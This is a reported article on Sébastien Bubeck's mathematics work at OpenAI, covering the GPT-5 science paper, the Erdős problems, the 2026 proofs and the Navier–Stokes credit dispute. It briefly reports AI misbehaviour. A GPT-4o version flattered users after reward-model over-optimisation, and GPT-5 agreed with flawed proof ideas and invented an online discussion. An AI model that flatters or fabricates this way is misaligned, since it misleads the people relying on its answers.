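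This explains why people should set the goals, but not why the world would need more scientists to do it. One of his examples also shows that human and machine judgment are hard to combine. On Lee's podcast, he cited a study of medical diagnosis in which doctors were right about 75% of the time, ChatGPT about 90%, and doctors using ChatGPT only about 80%. Bubeck concluded that how a tool presents its answers matters at least as much as its intelligence.

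By August 2026 he was helping to organize a meeting of about 40 mathematicians at OpenAI's offices on the future of their field. According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto described a worst case in which human expertise in mathematics disappears. Bubeck said that this was "not necessarily a future that we want" and described other possibilities. Mathematics might come to resemble software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or physics, with AI models serving as the particle accelerators. It could also become more like curating a museum, with people choosing among AI's discoveries. He also suggested that perhaps mathematicians should think about switching to AI safety.

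That last suggestion is about the closest Bubeck has come to connecting his own field with AI safety, but it was advice to mathematicians, not an explanation for joining OpenAI. He does not seem to have publicly linked his move to safety. By contrast, Jacob Tsimerman, who helped organize the same meeting, had announced only weeks earlier that he was moving to OpenAI to work on AI safety. He made the announcement while accepting mathematics' closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize.

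When asked, Bubeck does talk about models misbehaving. In 2025 Lee brought up a version of GPT-4o that had flattered its users, even praising the deliberate mistakes in Lee's test diagnoses. Bubeck explained that OpenAI trains its models partly with a "reward model", a second language model that scores their answers, and that nobody fully understands why it scores one answer above another. Pushing too hard for high scores had led to the flattery. "We became too good at what we were doing," he said. OpenAI withdrew that version.

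## What the work in science and mathematics has produced

In November 2025, thirteen months after the news that he was leaving Microsoft, Bubeck and thirteen co-authors published a long paper on what OpenAI's model GPT-5 could do for working scientists. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) collects about a dozen case studies from fields including mathematics, physics and biology. Specialists wrote most of them about their own problems, describing what they asked the model, where it went wrong and how much help it needed. Bubeck is listed first because the names are in alphabetical order, but he wrote the opening case study and co-wrote two of the four sections on new results, so this is the best-documented work he has done at OpenAI.

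Half of the authors worked at OpenAI. They included Mark Sellke, with whom Bubeck had proved his theorem on the size of networks, and Ronen Eldan, whose bedtime reading had led to the Phi project. Eldan also co-authored Phi-4, so at least one more member of that team had left for OpenAI.

The results were uneven. The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro, the version that reasons for longest, for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes it wrongly answered that there were none of interest. Lupsasca then had it solve the same problem in flat space as a warm-up, and when he repeated the original question, it found the right symmetries in 18 minutes. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that the model explained an old result his laboratory had never understood. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, found GPT-5 good at locating references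 and at explaining why some of his ideas could not work, but it had not yet made a decisive contribution to his research. When he gave it a sketchy idea for a proof, it tended to agree and supply details that turned out to be wrong when examined.

These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the authors chose them and did not count failed attempts. The paper could have looked much the same whether the model succeeded on 12 problems out of 20 or 12 out of 2,000. Critics had made the same complaint about the Sparks paper. This time, though, experts had checked the answers. Bubeck and his colleagues also warned that GPT-5 could confidently make mistakes and defend them, and that small changes to a prompt could change the outcome.

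### How GPT-5 Pro improved a bound

Bubeck's own case study concerns gradient descent, the most basic method for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function f. From a point xₙ, the algorithm moves downhill to

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ),

where ∇f is the slope and η is the step size. If L is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, the method is sure to reach the bottom when η is less than 2/L. That much is textbook material. In 2025 Guy Barzilai, Ohad Shamir and Moslem Zamani asked something new: does each step lower f by no more than the step before it did? If so, a plot of f against the number of steps is itself a convex curve, steep at first and then flattening out.

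In the first version of their paper, they proved that the answer is yes for any η up to 1/L and that it can be no above 1.75/L. They did not know the answer for values in between. In the second version, they proved that the answer is yes up to 1.75/L.

On August 20, 2025, Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the bound. After about 17 and a half minutes it had a proof that worked up to 1.5/L, two-thirds of the way across the gap. Write Dₖ for the drop in f at step k, and Δₖ for the change in slope from one point to the next. The proof arrives at

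Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (1/L + 1/(2L) − η) ‖Δₖ‖².

The 1/(2L) comes from a standard fact about how far a smooth convex function lies above its tangent, and the 1/L comes from another about how the slope changes along a step. When η is at most 1.5/L, the bracket is not negative, so no drop can be larger than the one before. The human proof of the better bound needed a cleverer weighting of several inequalities.

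Bubeck checked the proof and looked through the model's reasoning to make sure it had not found the second version on the web. He thought some experts could have done the same in hours and most in a few days. He also said that OpenAI's internal models, which could think for a few hours, had found the full 1.75/L without seeing the paper.

GPT-5 Pro's answer added nothing to the subject, since people had already published a better one. The experiment is still more convincing than most of those in the Sparks paper, because Bubeck picked a question too recent to be in the training data. He also said it was the first paper he had tried, which makes cherry-picking less likely, but a single trial is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed.

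### The Erdős problems

The paper also covers an episode that embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists questions left by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, an OpenAI executive posted that the company's model had "solved" ten of the open ones. Many people took this to mean ten new proofs. Within days Bloom pointed out that the model had found answers already in print. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and the executive deleted the post.

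Much of the confusion came from the word "open". Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney explained in the November paper that on Bloom's site, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a solution and not found one. Bubeck and colleagues put the ten answers in a chapter on literature search, separate from their new results, which is how OpenAI should have presented them originally.

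Finding these existing solutions was still useful. Erdős had posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. GPT-5 Pro found it on the first attempt from a screenshot of the problem's page. The solution to problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The solution to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems, and most of the work was in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated.

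The opposite mistake, taking a known proof for a new one, is harder to catch. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had puzzled Gopalan since about 2015. GPT-5 gave them several faulty arguments and invented an online discussion in which one of them had supposedly asked the question, then produced an elegant, correct proof of half the answer. They worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the whole answer almost three years earlier, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's. When asked afresh, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper.

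GPT-5 also contributed to new proofs. Sawhney and Sellke settled problem 848 by combining an idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site. Coester used the model to prove new limits on online algorithms, which must make decisions before they have all the information. Bubeck had two results, with Sellke and Steven Yin. One was a set of inequalities about small patterns in tree-shaped networks, which he had studied a decade earlier. The other concerned a problem from a 2012 conference about inferring from a single snapshot how a network grew. The authors described these contributions as "modest in scope but profound in implication".

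Ernest Ryu's work from the same autumn, before he joined OpenAI, gives a clearer idea of how much the human did. It concerned Nesterov's method, a faster relative of gradient descent. Mathematicians knew that the method brings a function down to its lowest value, but if the function reaches that value at many points, the algorithm might in principle keep drifting among them. Ryu wanted to prove that it settles on one. By his account, he spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI, then solved it in 12 with ChatGPT, checking each step himself. He already knew the problem well when he began those 12 hours, so the two times don't measure how much ChatGPT sped him up. Ryu published the proof with Uijeong Jang, and Bubeck was not an author.

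### OpenAI's results in 2026

By the following spring OpenAI's models were solving much harder problems with much less help.

| Announced | Result | Effort disclosed | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | None in the announcement | Outside mathematicians |
| August 1 | Ten results in mathematics and computer science | About $2,000 in tokens | Lean |
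| September 8 | Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Lean |
| October 6 | Results on 372 problems | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average | Lean for 42% |
| October 26 | Local smoothing conjecture | Not known | Lean |

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. OpenAI published most of these results under its own name, without crediting individual researchers. Bubeck's role seems to be publicly documented only for Navier–Stokes, and there mainly as a spokesman and negotiator. He may have contributed a great deal to the other results, since several accounts describe him as leading OpenAI's work in mathematics, but that does not make him an author of them.

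The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 such pairs and a square grid about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and he conjectured that the number could never grow much faster than n itself. OpenAI (2026) explained that its model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a value this small contradicts the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed δ above zero. Erdős had built his grid from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi. The model replaced them with more elaborate number systems whose extra symmetries create more differences of length one.

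Bloom, who had corrected the October post, contributed to the companion paper. His answer to whether the proof taught mathematicians something new was "a moderated yes". Melanie Matchett Wood made a complaint much like the one about Alon's proof. She said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not credited very similar ideas in the literature, and that it would be "professional malpractice" for a human who knew of those ideas not to credit them.

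The August results ranged from sphere packing in high dimensions to three more Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help but that the arguments were the model's own, and that claiming human authorship would misrepresent both. It put the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per solution, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

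In October, OpenAI gave the kind of figure that the GPT-5 paper could not provide. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 research problems and that the company had published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the 372 and had solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried, which is a remarkably high rate for questions that specialists had failed to answer. The results also took little computing time, an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

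A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the 372 results. On October 7, one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues considered this normal for research at this level. Errors can spread easily because the manuscripts build on one another. For example, the manuscript on whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other results from the same release.

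The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, is roughly that waves cannot stay extremely concentrated for long. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day, according to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). People had proved only the two-dimensional case, in 2019. OpenAI announced the proof together with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. That hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, the conjecture in the motion Bubeck had defended in 2024, so disproving it does not settle P ≠ NP. OpenAI called the new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

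### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations break down. Two of the problem's four official versions allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's agents settled those two versions by constructing a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

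OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. On September 1, its staff heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They assigned different versions of Navier–Stokes to separate groups of agents. They also tried easier problems, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. About 100 agents solved a version of Euler with no outside force in around 50 hours. The staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The agents produced the proof on September 5, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution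 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

People therefore still directed the search, much like the professor in Bubeck's comparison. But according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and that the team could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems in what Buckmaster called a personal collaboration. Quanta Magazine reported that they announced a solution of the Euler problem with a smooth outside force about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. In a published statement, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and then concentrated on outside forcing, which Scientific American described as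 an often ignored part of the problem.

Buckmaster wrote that he spoke by phone on September 6 with Bubeck and another OpenAI employee, who offered to let him write the Navier–Stokes paper alone. He said Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent [Alpöge] removed from authorship" and said things would be much simpler if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic. Buckmaster turned down the offer. When he said he might go public, he was asked why he would ruin his career, which he described as a threat. He also disputed Bubeck's claim that the proof had needed "very little human input", saying he learned during the conversation that a whole team had been involved.

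Bubeck replied on X on September 8. TNW reported that he said he had "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work. By his account, they had been discussing whether Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. That was when he said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic. He apologized for the career remark, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words", but said he had made it in response to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press and had taken it back immediately.

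Bubeck also confirmed that a screenshot of his first message to Alpöge was genuine. In it he offered to share everything, including the prompts, and said that all academic credit would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. Altman defended him within half an hour, writing that the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". Altman also confirmed that rumors about Anthropic had prompted OpenAI's attempt.

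The two sides agree that Bubeck wished Alpöge worked elsewhere, but they disagree about what he asked for. According to TNW, no independent body has examined the calls or messages.

They also differ over where the ideas came from. Scientific American reported that, at a press briefing on September 8, Bubeck denied the rumors about the proof's origins and said OpenAI's model had solved Euler independently and by totally different means. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and it recognized their priority on the forced Euler problem. But Buckmaster said the pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and that he did not know whether OpenAI had used them. OpenAI said that no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely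 to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.
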